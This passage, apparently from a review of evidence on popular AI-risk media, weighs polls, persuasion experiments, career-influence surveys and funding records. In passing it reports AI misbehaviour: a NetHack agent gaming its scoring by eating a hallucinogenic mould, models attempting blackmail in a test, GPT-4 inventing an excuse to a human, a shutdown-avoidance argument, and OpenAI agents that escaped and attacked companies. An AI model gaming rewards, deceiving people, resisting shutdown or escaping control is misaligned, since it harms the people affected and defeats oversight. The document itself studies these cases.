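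Dharna and colleagues collected 26 true stories that illustrate the same point, most of them from the researchers involved. In one, a program playing the dungeon game *NetHack* had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than its makers expected. They discovered that it was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. Whenever a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring system counted the task as done. This story is probably less likely to spread than Hamilton's because nobody dies in it.

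Simplification becomes a problem when it teaches people something they will have to unlearn. In a footnote to the GPT-4 document, OpenAI explains that a system might avoid being shut down because it will fail at its goal if it does not last long enough or cannot get the resources it needs, even if the goal never mentions survival. This leaves out a great deal, including whether training produces systems that plan this way and Thorstad's objection about competing goals, but readers who learn about those later can add them to what they already know. Someone who has heard that a drone "had a mind of its own" will expect a conscious machine that rebels, and may stop worrying on learning that software has no mind of its own.

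Accuracy need not take many more words:

| Claim as people often repeat it | Short version that the source supports |
|---|---|
| AI blackmails people 96 per cent of the time | Two models tried blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a test that closed off their other options |
| GPT-4 hired a human and lied to protect itself | GPT-4, under orders to hire a human, made up an excuse to get a puzzle solved |
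| A drone killed its operator in a simulation | A colonel described an imaginary drone that kills its operator to score points |
| Half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction | Half of 162 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment |

The versions on the right are less exciting, so a creator who is competing for clicks has a reason to avoid them.

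These four claims are well known partly because something went wrong with them, and they do not come from a systematic study of accuracy. They therefore cannot show how often popular accounts of AI risk are inaccurate, or whether alarming accounts are less accurate than reassuring ones. Swoboda and colleagues tested whether arguments hold up, and say they were not trying to represent each critic exactly. Koçak and colleagues analysed 1,943 conclusions from Lex Fridman's interviews but did not judge whether the premises were true. Estimating an error rate would require checking every sourced claim in a random sample of popular works.

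Even that would miss much of the argument, because a fact-checker can compare a blackmail rate with Anthropic's chart but has nothing to compare when the speaker leaves a premise unstated. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated about nine in ten of their factual premises, but left out about a third of their claims about cause and effect.

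## Experiments and polls on whether popular media change minds

Mistakes in a popular account matter most if people believe it. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking people for their views before and after a talk, article or video. The better studies also compare these people with others who saw something else. Nearly all the studies measured opinions on the same day.

### A book talk at Harvard

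In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made his case in about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, and then took questions. Kestin raised objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them filled in matching surveys before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The survey question included the assumption that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median's larger rise, from 50 to 70 per cent,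 was a move of only one answer range, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups started with similar estimates, so by the end newcomers rated the danger higher than the self-described experts did. The experts may already have taken the arguments into account, or they may have known better replies. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the fall in their average could easily be chance. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, which may have affected how much people thought they had known beforehand.

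The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. No control group answered twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing a speaker argue for one, although answering anonymously should have reduced that pressure. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, had both been on stage.

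### Experiments with a comparison group

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows why a control matters. Each person read one of eleven arguments, including a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and estimated the risk from AI before and after. Overall, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 per cent for the real arguments. The dummy was among the least effective at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Some changes were probably accidental, since people who answered with a slider found it hard to hit the same number twice. The changes at Harvard were much more one-sided, so such accidents are unlikely to explain them.

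In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. The effect of a video or podcast in which nobody disagrees may therefore shrink once people hear the other side. The Harvard audience did hear objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep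 the writing similar.

In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third and largest, with 4,800 people, the rise was 0.25 points, equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. The same headlines had no consistent effect on views of present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered people's rating of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. In the third, the rating rose slightly, but the change was not significant.

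These experiments are good evidence that even a few headlines can change opinions slightly, and they count against the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion. They are weaker evidence about politics, because survey participants can worry about many things at once while legislators have limited time. Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong. He also doubts the political version, because campaigners on present harms and on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work.

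In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried about present risks". But participants rated present harms as more likely than future catastrophes and about equal to them in impact. Someone could think a catastrophe unlikely and still worry about it more than about misinformation.

Whole articles have also changed opinions. A master's student at Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read either a frightening, a hopeful or a mixed article about catastrophic AI risk. Among people who read the frightening article, 9 per cent gave the risk the highest score on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the other two. All three articles increased support for a federal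 AI regulator, and the frightening one did not clearly increase it more than the others.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans read extracts from three published articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The study compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. It also asked different questions before and after about safety testing and loss of control, which may explain part of any change in those answers. The result about society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

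In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI. Some, chosen at random, got a version that described AI in human terms, for instance as thinking and making decisions. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views. This is reassuring about loose wording in an ordinary explainer, but a story about a machine that kills its operator might have a different effect.

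Dates may matter less than people on both sides of the *AI 2027* dispute assume. In a March 2024 experiment described by UC Merced, randomly chosen groups read that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The result may not apply to *AI 2027*, because a month-by-month story about the end of the world is much more vivid than a paragraph about jobs.

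### When the readers are AI researchers

Field also asked the AI experts in the survey to read something. Each got one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why AI might pursue the wrong goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic scenario set in the near future
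- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the comparison

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the frightening scenario did not clearly shift them more than the *Wired* article did. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predictions that simply extended a trend line.

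Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups this small, Field could have missed even a fairly large difference between the texts.

Familiarity with the arguments might explain why experts at Harvard were harder to persuade, but it doesn't explain this result. Harvard's experts said they knew the arguments for AI risk very well, whereas most of Field's participants knew machine learning but had barely heard of instrumental convergence. The people at Harvard who changed their views most were also new to the arguments, yet Field's participants hardly changed theirs. Perhaps technical knowledge made them harder to persuade, or perhaps a few minutes of reading is less persuasive than an hour in a room with Soares.

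### Videos, books and lasting effects

The Existential Risk Observatory tested real videos in the study of 500 American and Dutch participants that included the clip of Hawking. Ten groups of 50 each saw a different video or article. On average, participants' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had a larger effect than articles. When the Observatory combined this study with its later one, longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, but length mattered less for videos.

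Neither study had a control group. People who have just watched a clip about AI and extinction can also guess what the researchers want to hear, especially when the next question is on the same topic.

Randomised tests of a whole film or book about AI risk are hard to find, as are studies that survey the same people again months later. The Observatory did not measure how long the effects it found lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If the same held here, the average rise of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4.

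A better test need not cost much. For example, the Russian group that offered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 1,700 olympiad winners could have offered it to a random half and asked all the winners about AI six months later. Any difference between the two halves would be due to the offer, even though only some of the winners would have accepted the book and fewer would have read it.

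### An argument for talking about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argues that campaigners should not lead with extinction. It says people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find a machine takeover too remote from their own lives.

In October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most age groups and other subgroups.

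The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The test also didn't require participants to sign anything, and it took place before OpenAI's agents escaped. In the summer of 2026, Engagious found that people supported six AI safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which fits the case for starting with everyday harms. But given how Engagious's participants reacted to the attack on Hugging Face, messages about extinction might do better if the earlier test were repeated today.

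### National polls and the problem of credit

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared that poll with four other surveys in November.

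Figures were also high in July 2023, when 70 per cent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the two results cannot show whether concern has risen. People can also agree that a danger is serious when a pollster names it, even if they never think about it otherwise. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation asked people in five countries about the most important problems, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

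Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* uses a question that does not mention AI. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many include AI, robots or computers:

| Date | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

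The latest survey had 300 participants from Prolific, so the post's title is too broad in referring to the American public. According to the post, some people did not take the questions seriously, and 34 per cent is not very meaningful on its own. The trend is better evidence, because the Observatory asked the same question each time, and a ten-point rise within a year is probably too large to be chance.

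It is unclear how much the year's films, books and videos contributed to that rise, because in the same months AI systems became much more capable, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked other companies, and people grew more anxious about jobs and data centres. No group of Americans lived through all this without the media coverage, so researchers have no comparison group. The Observatory's post suggests that faster progress and the escaped agents, together with the attention they received, may have caused the rise, but its survey cannot show how much each contributed.

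Even in principle, the effects of events and media are hard to separate. Almost everyone learned about the escaped agents from journalists, podcasts and posts, but those reports would not have existed without the attack. Pollsters could learn more by questioning the same people every few months and recording what they had watched and read in between, though people who choose to watch videos about AI would still differ from those who don't.

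Rough arithmetic can at least put an upper limit on the direct effect of any one work. The cinema audience for *The AI Doc*, about 106,000 people, was around 0.04 per cent of American adults, too few to move a national poll noticeably even if everyone in it had changed their mind. Even if each of the first 10 million views of 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027* had come from a different American adult, a far too generous assumption, the video would have reached only about 4 per cent of them. If a third of those viewers became more worried, the same share as at Harvard, the national figure would rise by a little over one percentage point. A video can still have a larger effect if a reporter, a podcast host or a senator sees it and passes the argument on.

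## Introductory guides, courses and careers: what surveys of entrants show

A popular work can matter even if it barely changes national poll results, because a few people who see it may go on to work on AI risk. Most of them will want something longer and more systematic first. In several surveys, people who work in the field, or might, have reported what led them to it.

### Guides and courses

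Three introductory guides to AI risk are free online. AISafety.info, built by volunteers from Robert Miles's Discord server, is for people with no background and answers questions such as why nobody could simply switch off a dangerous AI. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes through the book chapter by chapter and answers objections that Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for. 80,000 Hours' problem profile on AI is a long article for people choosing a career. It makes the case for working on the risk, considers the main objections and suggests what to do next.

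Two free online textbooks take more effort to read. The Center for AI Safety wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* for students and practitioners, and it covers ethics and governance as well as the technology. AI Safety Atlas, from a French nonprofit, is closer to current technical research.

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in which small groups read set texts and discuss them with a facilitator. It grew out of a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which student groups also adopted. Adam Kaufman, now a researcher at Redwood Research, joined Harvard's version and made most of his close friends there. He thinks he probably needed to be around clever people who planned to work on AI safety to consider it seriously himself.

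### What people in the field credit

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. AI was one of several subjects they worked on. Open Philanthropy guesses that the typical respondent spent three hours on the questionnaire.

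Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had increased their "expected positive impact on the world", compared with people of similar ability and background, and then chose the four most important items. Many answers, such as a supportive family, had nothing to do with any movement or publication. Among answers that named a particular person, organisation, work or group, organisations got about 40 per cent of the credit and direct contact with particular people got 30. Books, blogs and other content got 15 per cent, and discussion groups and forums got 10. But the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer each got about as much credit as some entire organisations.

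Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 people who included staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising newcomers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a member of the team responsible, gives the share who named each item among their four main influences without being shown a list. These are some of the results:

| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
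|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Ord and Alexander together received 70 mentions, fewer than university groups did, and some people may have named more than one of them. Yudkowsky's total presumably includes mentions from readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. No YouTube channel or podcast appears in the published list, whose least-mentioned items were each named by five people, although some people who named 80,000 Hours may have meant its podcast.

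The team was partly assessing its own grants. It found some respondents through organisations it funded, and respondents knew who was running the survey. The post warns that this may have skewed the answers, including the headline result that 60 per cent named something the team was funding.

When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 61 per cent said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruist resource they had used. In Coefficient Giving's survey, only 20 per cent put it among their top four influences. Coefficient Giving's respondents could also name a partner or a parent, but it should be easier to make a top four than to come first. Most of the gap probably exists because people who answer a survey from 80,000 Hours tend to be those it has helped.

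### Why the surveys lag behind the media

The EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, is open to anyone and gets many more responses. It asks how people came to effective altruism, which is only one route into AI safety. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6 per cent of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent from a book, article or blog post. The order was the same in 2024.

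Podcasts are harder to assess. Only about 2 per cent of the people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first met these ideas through one. But in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2 per cent of people who had joined effective altruism that year had come to it through podcasts, and 59 per cent of those credited Sam Harris. Harris had interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, and publicly pledged to give away part of his income.

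Both results can be right, because a survey of established staff reflects the media of several years earlier. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had first come across the ideas in 2015 or earlier, when few podcasts discussed them. The 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before *AI 2027* or the AI in Context channel existed, so it cannot show how many people these have brought in. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists both, and the organisation's own podcast, among projects that are "often someone's first introduction to the topic". That is plausible, though 80,000 Hours makes the channel and the podcast. The 2026 post also suggests that more people now come to AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism.

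Changes over time in LessWrong's survey are even harder to interpret. *2023 survey results* (2024) lists 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. A source's share could change by several percentage points just because different people answered. The popularity of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story in the 2024 survey is also weak evidence that it influenced careers, since many respondents did not consider themselves part of the alignment community.

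The evidence for videos is informal. Abramovitch polled roughly 50 people about video makers, and all of them named Robert Miles first. Three credited him with their careers, but Abramovitch did not ask about careers, so others might have said the same if he had. It is also unclear how much credit the three meant to give. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* describes their careers as "at least partially due to his videos", while Abramovitch wrote in the comments that they worked in the field "because of" the videos, which is a stronger claim.

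### From a book to a job

The 2026 post also includes accounts from people its author considers successful. These accounts show that there can be many steps between reading a book and getting a job, but they were chosen to illustrate the survey, so they cannot show which routes are common.

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He went to a rationality summer camp at 17 or 18, then made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group. He still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try the work before deciding whether to commit to it, and put him in touch with people already doing it. After a year of internships, he took a job at Anthropic. If a survey asked what led him into the field, he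 could reasonably name the story, the camp, the friends, the call or the internships.

Marius Hobbhahn's account gives less support to handing out books. Somebody gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He began AI safety research in 2022, went through the MATS training programme and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. When asked what had mattered most, he gave a list that included MATS, personal grants and people who already cared about the subject, but not the book. The book may have had little effect, or he may have stopped noticing its influence in the seven years before he began the research.

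Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, read the Harry Potter story and LessWrong at school but did not expect human-level AI soon. Years later, Ord's *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most urgent existential risk. He ranks his university's effective altruism group first among his influences, *The Precipice* second and the Harry Potter story fourth.

All three accounts describe early reading, and contact with people in the field before getting the job. The post suggests that events make a career change feel realistic to people who had only followed the subject online. It also argues that a course or retreat can be useful without being exceptionally good, whereas most people who write or make videos should not expect to reach many people. Someone deciding how to help might therefore do better to organise a reading group than to start a channel, although reading groups depend on written material.

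### Credit and cause

People do not remember their own influences very reliably. Open Philanthropy later showed its respondents a list of 34 organisations, works and groups, and asked which three had helped them most. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth now chose something they had left out of their earlier top four over something they had included. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when people chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of answers themselves. People may also wrongly remember having always held their current views.

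The results also depend on how researchers code the answers. If a friend casually recommended the Harry Potter story and the respondent loved it and moved on to LessWrong, Open Philanthropy counted the story as the introduction, not the friend. Under that rule, personal contacts introduced roughly 26 per cent of respondents. The figure rises to 36 per cent when it includes everyone for whom a personal contact played any part.

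The largest problem is that some people would have entered the field anyway. In the 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 people mentioned that they had come across two sources of these ideas independently, for example LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later discovered the connection. These people would still have had one source if the other had not existed. They mentioned this unprompted, so the true number is probably higher.

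Suppose 100 people work in a field and 30 of them name a certain book as a main influence. The book's credited share is 30 per cent. Now imagine that nobody had written it. Perhaps 18 of the 30 would have entered anyway, through a friend, a course or a different book, and 12 would not. Another four people never read it, but entered only because one of those 12 recruited them. Without the book, the field would be smaller by

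30 − 18 + 4 = 16 people,

so its counterfactual share, the part of the field that exists because of it, is 16 per cent. If it also put off five people who would otherwise have joined, the net gain is 11. A survey of the 100 could not find those five, because they are not in the field.

The same 12 readers may also have needed a training course to get a job. If so, all 12 count towards both the book and the course, because the field would have lost them if either had been missing. Counterfactual shares can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, and a donor who funded both could not claim to have brought in 24 people.

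The book may also have led the 18 who would have entered anyway to start sooner. If each started six months sooner, it added nine years of work in total. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety may have led her to take it seriously six months sooner.

The result depends on the figure of 18, the only one that nobody can observe. If 27 of the 30 would have entered anyway and the other three had recruited nobody, the counterfactual share would be 3 per cent, even though the survey answers would be the same. Open Philanthropy did ask respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect, but they could only guess. The surveys are good evidence that writing and videos play a part in many careers, but they can't reliably establish how many careers depended on them.

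### Who comes in, and who does not

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had unusually similar educations. Sixty-one per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, 68 per cent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working on one. This is partly because Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite. Forty-four per cent had taken their first degree at a top-15 university, compared with about 15 per cent in the open EA Survey of 2019.

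Popular media may also narrow the field by gender and race. In the 2024 EA Survey, 9.9 per cent of men had first heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten, compared with 3.4 per cent of women. Men were also about twice as likely to have come through LessWrong or a podcast, while women were more likely to have come through someone they knew or a local group. White respondents were three times as likely as others to have come through a podcast. But 80,000 Hours, which is also a publisher, had introduced 22 per cent of non-white respondents and 13 per cent of white ones. The differences may therefore have more to do with the particular blogs and shows, and who already follows them, than with media in general. The survey covers people who joined effective altruism, so the pattern among people who enter AI safety could be different.

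Relying on personal contact instead favours entrants from certain universities. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the benefit that respondents attributed to all effective altruism groups. A free website or video can at least reach students whose universities have no such group.

It is less clear whether popular media narrow the range of opinions. Just over one in ten people in the 2023 survey named Yudkowsky's writing among their main influences, so the field may not share his assumptions. Many had entered the field through arguments about charity, and their views on AI may come more from colleagues they met later.

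Works and organisations connected with the rationalist community tended to divide people. Respondents to the 2020 survey more often felt negatively about these than about other items on the list, and more often reported being harmed by them, although some scored well overall. The survey only reached people who had stayed involved, so it probably understates how many people this writing has driven away.

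## Money and independence: what grant and spending records show

Most of the guides, courses and videos that bring people into AI safety were free to their audiences and paid for by others. Grant databases, election filings and contracts often show who the funders were, but seldom whether the money changed what anyone said.

### Who pays for the warnings

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It supports 80,000 Hours, and so indirectly the AI in Context videos, but most of its AI money goes to research and policy. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is about eight times what Rational Animations had spent on all its videos.

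The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. Donors began paying to reach the general public more recently, and have spent less on it.

| Payer | What it paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Videos by Robert Miles | $39,000 in 2019 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 projects by online creators | A planned $100,000 a month |
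| Future of Life Institute | Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign | Up to $8 million at first |
| Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI | Articles and reporters' salaries | About $7,600 per article |

Manifund instead lets donors choose projects themselves on its website. Its pages show both the amounts people requested and the amounts they received. The Berkeley student's $14,800 for watch parties was a request, so it should not count as spending.

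Protect What's Human began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"), a Chinese article hostile to both sides, puts the budget for North Carolina alone at $1.2 million, as much as the institute planned to spend on creators in a year. The two main advertisements show a child on a bicycle, a farmer, a carpenter and young parents, with hardly any technology. The institute's announcement also quotes a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The institute, which campaigns on extinction, was therefore paying for messages about family and work, the subjects that did best in the Seismic Foundation's tests.

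The public relations firm running the campaign also recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make posts, however few followers they had. It paid them per post, within 10 to 15 working days. A paid teacher may believe everything in the post, but viewers will assume it was the teacher's own idea unless it is labeled as paid.

Other groups have sought staff or built software for the same purpose. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised a job, at up to $160,000 a year, that included finding creators and clip-makers to repost its material ("build the amplifier network"). AIGSI × AISGF, the joint pitch of two linked nonprofits, asks donors to fund targeted advertising and a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous. The chatbot's users rated themselves nearly halfway to having completely changed their minds. But there is no comparison group, and users who dislike arguing with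 a chatbot can leave without giving a rating.

### Living on grants, subscriptions or advertising

Rational Animations shows how much a channel can depend on its donors. It reported receiving about $4.4 million, and Chen and Abramovitch's data gave it about five views per dollar, or 22 million views. If advertising had paid $5 per thousand views, which is a guess at a normal YouTube rate, it would have earned

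22 million × $5 ÷ 1,000 = $110,000,

or 2.5 per cent of what it got in grants. The channel could not make cartoons of this quality without donors, who could shrink it or close it by turning down its next application.

This gives donors a great deal of power, but it doesn't show that they use it to write scripts. Yudkowsky published the story about simulated humans in 2008, long before anyone was paying for cartoons about AI risk, so the donors were funding the animation of an existing argument. Their preferences still mattered, since a studio that wanted to argue for staying calm might have struggled to raise $4.4 million from them.

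A newsletter would need about 49,000 annual subscriptions at $100 to raise that much after Substack's 10 per cent fee. No single subscriber could close it, but its readers may all want to hear the same thing, which can be as hard to resist as the wishes of a single funder. Advertising creates other conflicts of interest. The Cognitive Revolution has carried advertisements for Claude, whose maker its guests often discuss. Most AI safety grant-makers do not sell AI, though some own shares in companies that do.

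### What the $2.879 billion map counts

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes *AI Panic*, has been adding up this money for years. In a 2023 Techdirt article, she put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars, based on funders' websites and public lists of donations. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) cited her figure of more than $1 billion, and her October 2026 map of the field's funding showed $2.879 billion.

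If the second figure was close to $1 billion, the total grew by almost $1.9 billion in eleven months. Some funders gave more, but some of the growth probably comes from counting more kinds of money. The EA Forum entry *Macroscopic Ventures* puts that mid-sized funder's 2025 grants at about $30 million, and it would take more than sixty funders of that size to account for the increase.

Totals like this should separate what funders have paid from what they may pay later. Stan describes a possible $40 billion a year in future giving that depends on two AI companies going public. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, gives a rival total that separates the two. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group says a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, so most of the combined sum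 has not been spent. Even the $5.9 billion is hard to compare with Weiss-Blatt's figure, because it seems to include more than $611 million in political donations and because Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare. Some grants are published but never made, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's recommended grant to buy books for olympiad students.

Counting transfers between funders can also inflate a total. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a foundation, the foundation passes $6 million to a smaller fund, and the fund gives $2 million to a video studio. Adding up what each recipient received gives $18 million, although the donor gave only $10 million and only $2 million reached the studio.

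Then there is the question of what the money was for. Macroscopic's past grants went to a New York University programme on minds and ethics, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law and AI, among others, and these do not make popular media. A rough sum of the media spending on record looks like this:

- Rational Animations had spent more than all the other channels in Chen and Abramovitch's study together, so the whole group spent less than $8.8 million.
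- Protect What's Human had a first budget of up to $8 million.
- Two years of the Future of Life Institute's creator programme would cost $2.4 million.

That makes about $19 million, or 0.7 per cent of $2.879 billion. The total leaves out Tarbell, podcasts, sponsored episodes and *The AI Doc*, but even a figure five times as high would be under 4 per cent. The map supports Weiss-Blatt's older point that a small circle of donors pays for much of the field, but it is poor evidence of how much they spend on frightening the public.

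Weiss-Blatt could compile such totals partly because many of these funders publish their grants. Nobody can do the same for political nonprofits that keep their donors secret, often called dark-money groups, so the side that discloses more may look richer than it is.

### What opponents of regulation spend

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money to influence elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Huxiu reports that the PAC later claimed more than $140 million in donations and commitments.

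*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Together that is about a third of what the group had claimed. Running costs may explain part of the gap, and another part is the $25 million that Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees objected. The rule about pledges applies here as much as to the AI safety donors. Hashim and Irwin write for *Transformer*, which Tarbell publishes, and their article is sharply critical of Leading the Future, but readers can check their figures against federal filings.

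Leading the Future's largest expense was $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York politician who wanted to regulate AI. He lost to Micah Lasher, who then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Its opponents were spending more by then, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). A new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who has long worked on AI safety laws. Anthropic and the president of another AI company have therefore helped fund opposing sides of this argument.

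Most of this money went on elections. Build American AI, a dark-money nonprofit linked to Leading the Future's backers, is more relevant to paid messages about AI itself. In spring 2026, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread its message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, reproduces part of the *WIRED* article that exposed the offer. One sample line for creators, which began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", presented the sponsor's message as something they had just found out themselves.

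Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the article, knew about the campaign because an agency had tried to recruit her. Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, describes this as very funny, since Lorenz is the best-known reporter on paid political influencers. The price and script in her article therefore come from the people who were offering them. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no organisational ties to Leading the Future and had given it no company money, which doesn't rule out a personal donation from OpenAI's president.

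### The Urban Legend links

The 80-plus influencers Model Republic identified on X seem to have worked through Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays people for each click or sign-up they produce. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, found them by following their links. The links took readers through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and campaign, then on to the article. Many of the final web addresses named Urban Legend as the source of the visit.

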